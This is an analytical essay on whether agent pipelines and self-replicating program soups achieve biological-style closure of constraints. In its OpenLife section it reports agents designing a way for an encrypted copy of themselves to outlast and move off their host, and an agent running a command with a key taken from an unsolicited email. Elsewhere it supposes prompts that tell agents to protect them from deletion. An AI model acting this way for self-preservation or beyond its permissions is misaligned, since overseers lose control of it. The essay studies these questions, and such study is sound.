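In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues used programs closer to ordinary machine code. Their main soup starts with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. These move either of two pointers along the string, change a byte, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, or start or end a loop. Because programs and data share a string, a program can rewrite itself while it runs.

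In each round, or epoch, the simulation pairs programs at random. It joins each pair into one string of 128 bytes, runs it for up to 8,192 steps and cuts it in half again. It never adds or removes a program, so a new program can appear only where an old one has been altered. Random mutations also change bytes at a low rate.

A self-replicator, S, copies itself over its partner, F (for "food"):

S + F → S + S

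Agüera y Arcas and colleagues detected when self-replicators had taken over by compressing the whole soup, because a soup full of copies compresses much better than a random one. Takeovers occurred in 40% of 1,000 runs within about 16,000 epochs, and were about as frequent without mutation. When the researchers planted a working replicator, it took over within 128 epochs 22% of the time. Without a planted replicator, only 3 of 1,000 runs of that length had a takeover, which suggests that few of the successful replicators were in the soup from the start.

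Whether replicators took over depended heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, they took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, they never took over. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator the researchers could write by hand was 60 bytes long, and even a variant that allowed a 25-byte replicator produced none from random starts.

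They concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *BFF*, a follow-up by a team including two of the same researchers. They built a detector that can identify a single replicator before it spreads. In the interacting soup, the first replicator appeared after an average of 5 million programs. Generating programs at random took 29 million when all byte values were equally likely, but only 450,000, far fewer than in the soup, when half the bytes were instructions. Interaction was still needed for a replicator to spread, since programs that don't interact can't overwrite one another.

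### Why a self-replicator isn't closure

A replicator is a constraint on the process that turns food (F) into S, but the only constraints it helps produce are other copies of itself. If all copies count as one node, that node has a loop to itself but lacks the second constraint that closure requires. The food doesn't count as a second constraint, because the process uses it up and almost any string can serve as food.

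Knierim and colleagues' detector tests for this independence. It pairs a program with random noise, runs the pair, and then pairs the resulting copy with new noise, for five generations. It counts the program as a replicator if the copies reliably preserve at least 48 of its 64 bytes. A program that needed a particular partner would normally fail, so the detector would miss the kind of mutual production that closure requires. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues acknowledge that their simple picture of S and F leaves out sets of programs that reproduce only over several steps.

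Some replicators complicate this verdict because they write themselves backwards. A program P produces its mirror image, P′, and P′ produces P. If the two count as different constraints, they form a ring in which each depends on the other, as F and M do in AlChemy. But P and P′ do the same job, writing their own reverse onto the next string, so it seems more natural to treat them as one self-copier in two orientations. F and M do different jobs, since F produces longer functions and M always produces F.

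Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also ran programs on a simulation of a real processor, the Z80, and saw several kinds of replicator coexist in what they call "symbiotic ecosystems". These ecosystems are a more promising place to look for closure, but each kind could be copying itself without the others. A tester could find out by excluding one kind at a time and checking whether the others still get copied.

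### What the experimenters still fix

Neither soup has a master program, but both have rules that no program in the soup can change.

| | AlChemy | Computational Life (main soup) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | the lambda calculus | ten instructions, 64-byte programs |
| Interaction | one expression acts on another | two programs run as one |
| Time limit | 10,000 steps | 8,192 steps |
| Loss | one random expression for each new one | overwriting and mutation |
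| Start | random expressions | random bytes |
| Further rules | a ban on copying in many runs, and bans on some patterns | none |

These rules are external constraints, so they don't rule out closure. The ban on copying raises the most doubt, because it removes competitors that would otherwise take over. But once an organisation had formed, Fontana and Buss could usually lift the ban without harming it. Even at the start, accepting only 75% of copies was typically enough for organisations to develop, and Mathis and colleagues found large sets without any ban.

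The software that carries out the collisions resembles the frozen model in an agent system, since every process depends on it and nothing in the soup alters it. Unlike the model, it can't supply a missing part. If F and all its relatives disappear, the software can still apply and simplify expressions, but a new F will appear only if some other collision happens to produce one.

Random removal is what makes continued production necessary. With 1,000 expressions in the soup, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of removal every time a collision adds a new one. About 37% of the original expressions are left after 1,000 such collisions, and fewer than 1% after 5,000. An expression can stay in the soup for long only if others keep producing it. Nothing in the lambda calculus makes expressions wear out, so the experimenters impose this decay, whereas an enzyme breaks down through its own chemistry. (Whether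 simulated production and decay count as the real thing is a separate dispute.)

AlChemy removes an expression only when a collision adds one. If a tester kept F out by having the simulation reject every collision that would produce it, the soup would end up almost entirely as copies of M. These would no longer produce anything, so nothing would be removed and they would last forever. F would then seem unnecessary, even though nothing could replace a lost M. To avoid this, the tester has to keep removing expressions at a steady rate, whether or not collisions add new ones.

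## Whether prompts and code need one another to persist

A cell must keep making enzymes because they break down, but saved prompts and programs stay on the disk whether or not any agent acts. They may therefore not need the loop that produced them, which is an objection even to a pipeline with a perfect loop. The expressions in AlChemy don't wear out by themselves either, and they have to keep producing one another only because the simulation keeps removing them.

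In the worked pipeline, an orchestrator's prompt O, a worker's prompt W and a tool T formed a ring, and the harness deleted old versions after a few days. If the harness stopped deleting them and the company switched off all its agents for a year, O, W and T would be unchanged when the agents started again. A frozen cell can also survive a long pause, but its parts begin to break down again once it thaws. Running the agents doesn't wear out their files, because reading a text doesn't change it.

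### Why a ring needs parts that fail

One could answer that dependence is about how a constraint comes to exist. Even a file that lasts forever might never have been written without the other files.

But origins alone can't form a ring, which requires agents to remake at least one item with the help of something that came after it. If nothing ever fails, each item needs to be made only once. Earlier items can't have needed later ones, so the graph is a chain, as it is in an append-only library.

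Regular rewriting doesn't make the parts need one another to persist either. Suppose an agent uses T to rewrite O every day. Some passages in today's O may exist only because of T, which gives today's O an arrow from T. But if yesterday's O can still produce a good W, and the old T still works, the pipeline can continue without any rewriting. The parts would need one another to persist only if something made the old versions stop working.

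Closure requires that every part eventually go wrong unless renewed. If O and W eventually go wrong but T never does, agents can always use T to renew O, and O to renew W. The pipeline is then a chain that starts from T, even if agents sometimes rewrite T.

### Files, runs and outdated instructions

Three kinds of thing in an agent system might need renewal:

| | What ends | What remains | What renewal requires |
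|---|---|---|---|
| Stored file | nothing, unless a disk fails or somebody deletes the file | the text and its effect | another copy |
| Subagent's run | the run and any text it didn't save | saved files | a prompt and something to start a new run |
| Outdated instruction | its useful effect | the text | information about what changed |

The agents have to do almost nothing to preserve stored files. Disks fail, but storage software copies the data and technicians replace the hardware, regardless of what the files contain. A stored prompt or tool therefore doesn't depend on any other in the pipeline to persist.

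The designers can create a need by having the harness delete old files, because the pipeline would then stop unless the agents replaced them. But the designers choose the rate of decay and could set it to zero without harming anything. A cell has no such setting. It destroys some of its own working proteins, and the rest eventually break down too.

Runs end even without such a rule. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long run eventually fills it. When the run ends, any unsaved text in the window is lost.

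Two agents, A and B, could need each other if neither can write files and each holds the only copy of the instructions for briefing the other's successor. When A's context is full, B briefs a new A, and later the new A briefs a new B. If B is missing when A's run ends, nobody can brief a new A. The two sets of instructions meet the formal conditions for closure, and each lasts only as long as the run that holds it. However, saving the instructions for briefing a new A to a file would end this mutual dependence, and most harnesses save such files for this reason.

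Saving an instruction doesn't keep it from becoming outdated. Suppose W tells a worker to download the company's records from a certain web page, and the company moves the page. W's text is unchanged, but it no longer leads the worker to build a working T, which is the effect W must have to count as a constraint here.

This is the best source of a real need for renewal, since nobody has to impose it and another copy would be just as outdated. But it doesn't follow that O, W and T need one another. An agent might find the new page with an ordinary web search and correct W without O or T. For the ring to matter, T, which lists the briefings that went wrong, would have to be the agents' only way to discover the problem. O and T would also have to go out of date, and repairing them would have to depend on the ring too.

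Agents can also make one another's texts outdated. If a worker changes the format of T's results, the passage in O that explains how to read them must be updated. A pipeline could need such repairs constantly, but the need would end if the agents stopped editing the files, whereas a cell's enzymes break down even if no other enzyme changes.

### Work that rebuilds its own constraints

For some theorists, closure requires a cycle of work as well as renewed text. The biologist Stuart Kauffman described a cycle in which constraints direct a flow of energy so that it does work, and the work regenerates the same constraints. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) credits Moreno and Mossio with developing this cycle into closure of constraints, and treats closure as what distinguishes a cell from a flame.

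An engine has only half of the cycle. Its cylinder walls make hot gas push in one direction, so the gas does useful work, but the engine doesn't use that work to build the walls. A cell, by contrast, uses energy from food to build the enzymes and membranes that direct its use of energy.

By this standard, an agent pipeline resembles the engine. When an agent writes a prompt, electricity provides the energy and the chips direct it. The new prompt may affect what later agents write, but it doesn't help build or repair a chip.

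A defender of the pipeline could reply that a gene is also a pattern that does hardly any work itself. But López-Díaz and Gershenson explain that genes help to build the molecules that read them, and that these molecules maintain and use the genes, a relation they call semantic closure. A frozen model reads the prompts in a pipeline, but none of those prompts helps to produce the model.

López-Díaz and Gershenson also compare kinds of system by what they call efficient closure, which requires a system to produce the constraints that drive its own processes. They expect a cell to have it, and a standalone language model, a fixed controller and a virus outside its host to lack it. The language model doesn't make or maintain its hardware, energy supply or training, or set the standards by which it succeeds or fails. López-Díaz and Gershenson present these profiles as hypotheses and don't rank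 the systems.

This comparison applies less directly to agent pipelines because it covers a model that only predicts text, whereas closure in a pipeline would be a property of the prompts and tools around the model. López-Díaz and Gershenson also say that their theory doesn't depend on what a system is made of. A language model could be one component of a larger system that repairs its own parts, and any claim about agency would then apply to the whole system.

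The main disagreement is over what can remain outside the set. Montévil and Mossio allow external constraints, so they could accept a closed set of prompts that relied on chips and a model it didn't produce. López-Díaz and Gershenson treat efficient, organisational and semantic closure as closely related descriptions of one property of living things. They would presumably object that the set doesn't produce whatever reads the prompts, which they would consider the most important part.

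Their requirement about time is harder for the pipeline to avoid. They argue that a living constraint works only for a limited period, and that other processes must regenerate it before it fails. Agreeing to treat the hardware as external wouldn't remove this problem. Instructions that go out of date might meet the requirement, though saved files don't.

López-Díaz and Gershenson also distinguish between the capacity to produce agents and the inheritance of an organisation. A factory can build robots without maintaining itself. When an organism reproduces, it passes on or reconstructs the constraints that allow its offspring to maintain themselves. An orchestrator that writes a thousand subagents resembles the factory. A hyperagent comes closer to inheritance, because its child receives the code for making further children. However, nobody has shown that hyperagents have any closure to pass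 on.

### Whether regenerated state is enough

Connor and Defant (2026), in *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis*, argue that physical production is the wrong standard for computers. They use the older term autopoiesis, or self-production, and claim that a simple program called Minary has it. (Connor is affiliated with Autopoetic, which supported the work, and a patent on Minary is pending.)

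Minary combines the judgements of several evaluators, which Connor and Defant call perspectives. Each perspective has a fixed competency for each topic and a correction that changes over time. In a simplified version with one topic, the program repeats three steps:

```
response       = signal − competency + correction
difference     = average response − own response
new correction = 0.98 × old correction + 0.02 × difference
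```

Suppose perspective A has a competency of 0.9, B has 0.5, and both corrections start at zero. The table shows the first step for two signals.

| Signal | A's response | B's response | Average | A's difference | B's difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.3 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

The signal raises or lowers every response equally, so it does not change the differences. The corrections therefore depend on the perspectives, not the signal. If the program keeps running, A's correction settles at 0.1 and B's at −0.1.

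Connor and Defant regard the corrections as the program's identity. They call the program organisationally closed because it continually regenerates these corrections without influence from outside signals. It is also open to its surroundings, since its average response depends on the signal. They anticipate the objection that updating numbers isn't like making proteins, and reply that demanding self-made code or hardware would "define computational autopoiesis out of existence". They also reject copying code as the standard, because a program that prints its own source code copies itself but does nothing to maintain itself.

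Connor and Defant have a point about hardware, because a standard that no program could meet cannot distinguish between programs. But they treat code the same way, even though programs can produce code. The expressions F and M in AlChemy produce each other, and hyperagents rewrite the code that does the rewriting. Requiring programs to produce code therefore rules out Minary but not every program.

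Minary also fails the deletion test. If somebody reset both corrections to zero, the program would rebuild them from the competencies and the update rule, neither of which it produces. Connor and Defant proved that the corrections approach the same long-run distribution from any starting point, so no earlier correction is necessary.

The two corrections don't need each other either. If a tester holds B's correction at zero, A's settles at about 0.13 instead of 0.1, so B's correction affects A's but isn't necessary for it. The dependency graph is a chain, in which the corrections depend on the fixed perspectives and rule but not the reverse. Connor and Defant say that perspectives could come and go while the program kept its identity, but Minary doesn't produce the new perspectives.

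### Autocatalytic networks

Vieira and Gabora (2026), in *Autocatalytic Constraint Closure as an Organizational Principle for Machine Consciousness*, also define closure by organisation, whatever the material. They use a theory from chemistry in which a catalyst enables a reaction without being used up, much like a constraint. The theory begins with a "food set" of items that the surroundings supply. A set of reactions qualifies as autocatalytic if it meets two conditions:

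- Each reaction has at least one catalyst that is in the food set or is a product of the set.
- The reactions can build all the ingredients they need from the food set.

Vieira and Gabora apply this kind of closure to minds and AI, with representations in place of molecules and mental operations such as analogy in place of reactions. They propose it as a necessary step towards machine consciousness, a much larger claim than a test of agent pipelines requires.

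The conditions don't distinguish a ring from a chain. In the original worked pipeline, the designer's text D leads to O, O to W, and W to T. If the food set contains D and the ordinary inputs to each run, then D catalyzes the production of O, O that of W, and W that of T. Every step has a catalyst from the food set or from an earlier step, so the whole chain qualifies, even though T doesn't help produce anything.

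Vieira and Gabora apply the theory to transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. A transformer processes text in layers, and in each layer an operation called attention combines information from different parts of the text. They describe attention as a reaction catalyzed by the "query", which selects the information. Earlier operations produce the query. But each layer builds on the one before it, so later representations can't help to produce earlier ones within a single pass through the network.

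Three small experiments illustrate the theory. In a simulated network of 20 items and 50 possible reactions, the largest autocatalytic set grew suddenly once the probability that an item catalysed a reaction passed about 0.13. The second experiment joined 100 points at random and measured the largest connected group as a stand-in for the largest autocatalytic set. A connected group can have no loops, so it is a poor stand-in for mutual dependence. In the third, the attention of a small transformer became more focused as it trained, which doesn't show that its representations needed one another.

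Vieira and Gabora make only modest claims about present systems. They describe a trained model's closure as static, since its parameters don't change. They suggest that when a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, a temporary autocatalytic network forms, then dissolves once the prompt changes. Their account therefore has the same gap as the agent pipelines, because the parameters last without being renewed and the temporary network has to form again from text the user supplies.

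Despite the weaknesses of these two accounts, closure may not require physical self-production. AlChemy is better evidence for the organisational view, because F and M pass the deletion test even though they are only code. This supports the view that text can have the right organisation. But F and M still rely on the simulation to remove old copies, so AlChemy doesn't answer the objection about decay.

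### Gas leaks and useful models

If text can qualify, closure may be too easy to achieve. Justin Garson thinks this is already a problem with physical systems. He imagines a laboratory gas leak that knocks out any scientist who tries to seal it. The leak persists because of its own effects, but nobody would say that its function is to preserve itself.

Defenders of closure reply that a process can support itself without its parts producing one another. Mossio and Moreno's example is balls on a frictionless billiard table, which could keep one another moving forever but never make or repair a ball. Mossio and Bich likewise deny that every circular process determines itself. The gas leak also lacks closure, because the gas prevents a repair but doesn't make the hole.

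A prompt could persist in the same way if it contained an instruction never to delete it, which might lead agents to keep it for years. Two prompts could also each contain an instruction to protect the other. But neither would make or repair the other, and if nobody was trying to delete them, both would last without the instructions. This kind of protection therefore doesn't answer the objection about stored text.

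Another reply to Garson is that no model can maximize generality, realism and precision at once, so scientists should judge closure by the experiments it leads to. In one project that used closure, researchers grew breast cells in a three-dimensional gel, where they could add or remove constraints to see how each one affects the developing tissue.

By this standard, the idea of closure is useful for studying agents even if no pipeline has it. Researchers who use it ask whether agents can still produce W without T, and not only how far the score falls. But its usefulness doesn't show that any pipeline has closure, just as the usefulness of modeling traffic as a fluid doesn't show that traffic is one.

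A model can also leave out something essential. In 1999, Moreno and Ruiz-Mirazo criticized computer simulations of metabolism for this. A cell has to coordinate reactions that take particular amounts of time and energy, but the simulations used arbitrary amounts. The same criticism applies to a pipeline whose harness deletes files after three days. If the designers changed the limit to thirty years, the agents would almost never need to replace the files, though the dependency graph would look the same.

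### What kept the OpenLife agents running

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) tried to give agents a practical reason to maintain themselves. They ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, with no assigned tasks and a limited budget. Each model call cost money, and an agent that ran out counted as dead.

Each agent works in sessions that keep no memory of earlier ones. A timer starts each session, and the harness gives the model the files that the agent wrote about who it is and how to act. Other processes record what happens during the session, organise the records into a memory and propose changes to the files. The files then shape the next session, forming a loop.

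The agents had to economise. At first, a timer woke an agent called sami every five minutes, and sami spent most of its daily budget waking up only to go back to sleep. Masumori and colleagues made the first large saving by lengthening the interval, and later let the agents set it themselves. Sami then rewrote one of its files as a message to "the next self who wakes up". The agents also learned to save money, to wait and to change their plans.

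The agents also had to adapt to their surroundings. Their mass posts attracted little interest, websites blocked their attempts to earn money, and logins failed. One agent, liv, accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking the sender. Afterwards the agents began to record how far they trusted each contact and to check results for themselves. Of everything in OpenLife, these changes come closest to renewing outdated instructions, because the old ways of working were no longer good enough.

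The agents began with a fixed balance of $600, and none earned enough to support itself before the money ran out. From 9 May, Masumori and colleagues provided a basic income of $15 a day. In mid-June a stranger bought sami's book of essays for $5, equal to eight hours of basic income. This was the first income that any of the agents had earned on its own.

People also created the agents' accounts, repaired failures and made changes to the software, often at the agents' request. A seventh agent helped with the software changes under human supervision. The agents' drive to survive may also have come partly from the researchers. In late April they removed a default instruction not to pursue self-preservation and began telling the agents that they were "artificial life". The agents started many more activities on their own initiative afterwards, but other parts of the system changed too, so Masumori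 and colleagues can't separate the causes.

The budget made the agents depend on money, but it didn't make their files depend on one another. An agent that runs out of money stops, but its files remain, and anyone who pays for more model calls can restart it. The agents themselves designed a procedure that relied on an encrypted copy of an agent outlasting its host machine. Once the group confirmed that the host had failed, the copy could move elsewhere.

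It is also unclear whether the loop between files and memory is necessary. A researcher could test this by repeatedly giving an agent the first version of its files and checking whether its sessions still worked. They probably would, since every agent started from a first version, though the agent might adapt less well. Masumori and colleagues do not claim that OpenLife shows closure or autopoiesis, and describe it as a place to study what self-maintenance would require.

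### Whether the people belong to the set

Since people kept the OpenLife agents running, one could ask whether the people and the agents belong to the same system. Under Montévil and Mossio's rule, if a group of mutually dependent constraints belongs to a larger closed set, only the larger set has closure. The heart and lungs maintain each other, for example, but closure belongs to the whole organism.

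The rule also helps with another of Garson's examples, a panic disorder in which each attack makes further attacks more likely. Garson argues that the theory would have to give the disorder a function because it maintains itself. But the nerves and glands involved are parts of a person, and closure belongs to the person as a whole. Moreno and Mossio can therefore call the disorder a malfunction of the nervous system, which regulates the other organs but here reacts to danger when there is none.

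Under the rule, the people who keep a pipeline of agents running join the set only if they depend directly on the pipeline to do that work, and the same holds for any other external constraint. The rule therefore doesn't absorb every pipeline into human society, even though no pipeline runs for long without people. The OpenLife researchers could create accounts and repair software without the agents, so they stay outside the set.

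Wages don't change this. If a technician repairs servers for a company that earns its money from agents, her ability to repair them depends on the agents' work only indirectly, as with the hunters and cooks.

The result is different if the agents produce her skill. Suppose the servers change so often that technicians can find faults only with a guide that agents keep rewriting, and the agents run on the servers that the technicians repair:

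```
guide → technicians' skill → working servers → guide
```

The guide goes out of date as the servers change, the skill goes out of date with it, and the servers break down. Each part needs the others to renew it, so this ring would answer the objection about decay without needing a deletion rule. A tester would have to check that the technicians couldn't manage without the guide and that nobody else could write it.

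By Montévil and Mossio's rule, closure would then belong to the ring that includes the people's skill. Suppose the agents' prompts also formed their own loop, which depended on the rest of this ring and helped maintain it. Before people came to depend on the guide, that loop could have been a closed set with external help, but now it would be only part of one. As the technicians came to need the agents more, it would become less accurate to say that the agents maintained themselves.

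Mossio and Bich allow that symbioses and ecosystems, which also join several organisms, might have closure. Montévil and Mossio add that part of a larger closed set can have a "tendency to closure", which is stronger when its members are more closely connected. El-Hani and colleagues have used this idea to describe the functions of organisms in the small ecosystem inside a bromeliad plant. A tightly connected group of prompts could have a strong tendency to closure within a system of agents, servers and technicians, even though the group wouldn't be closed by itself.
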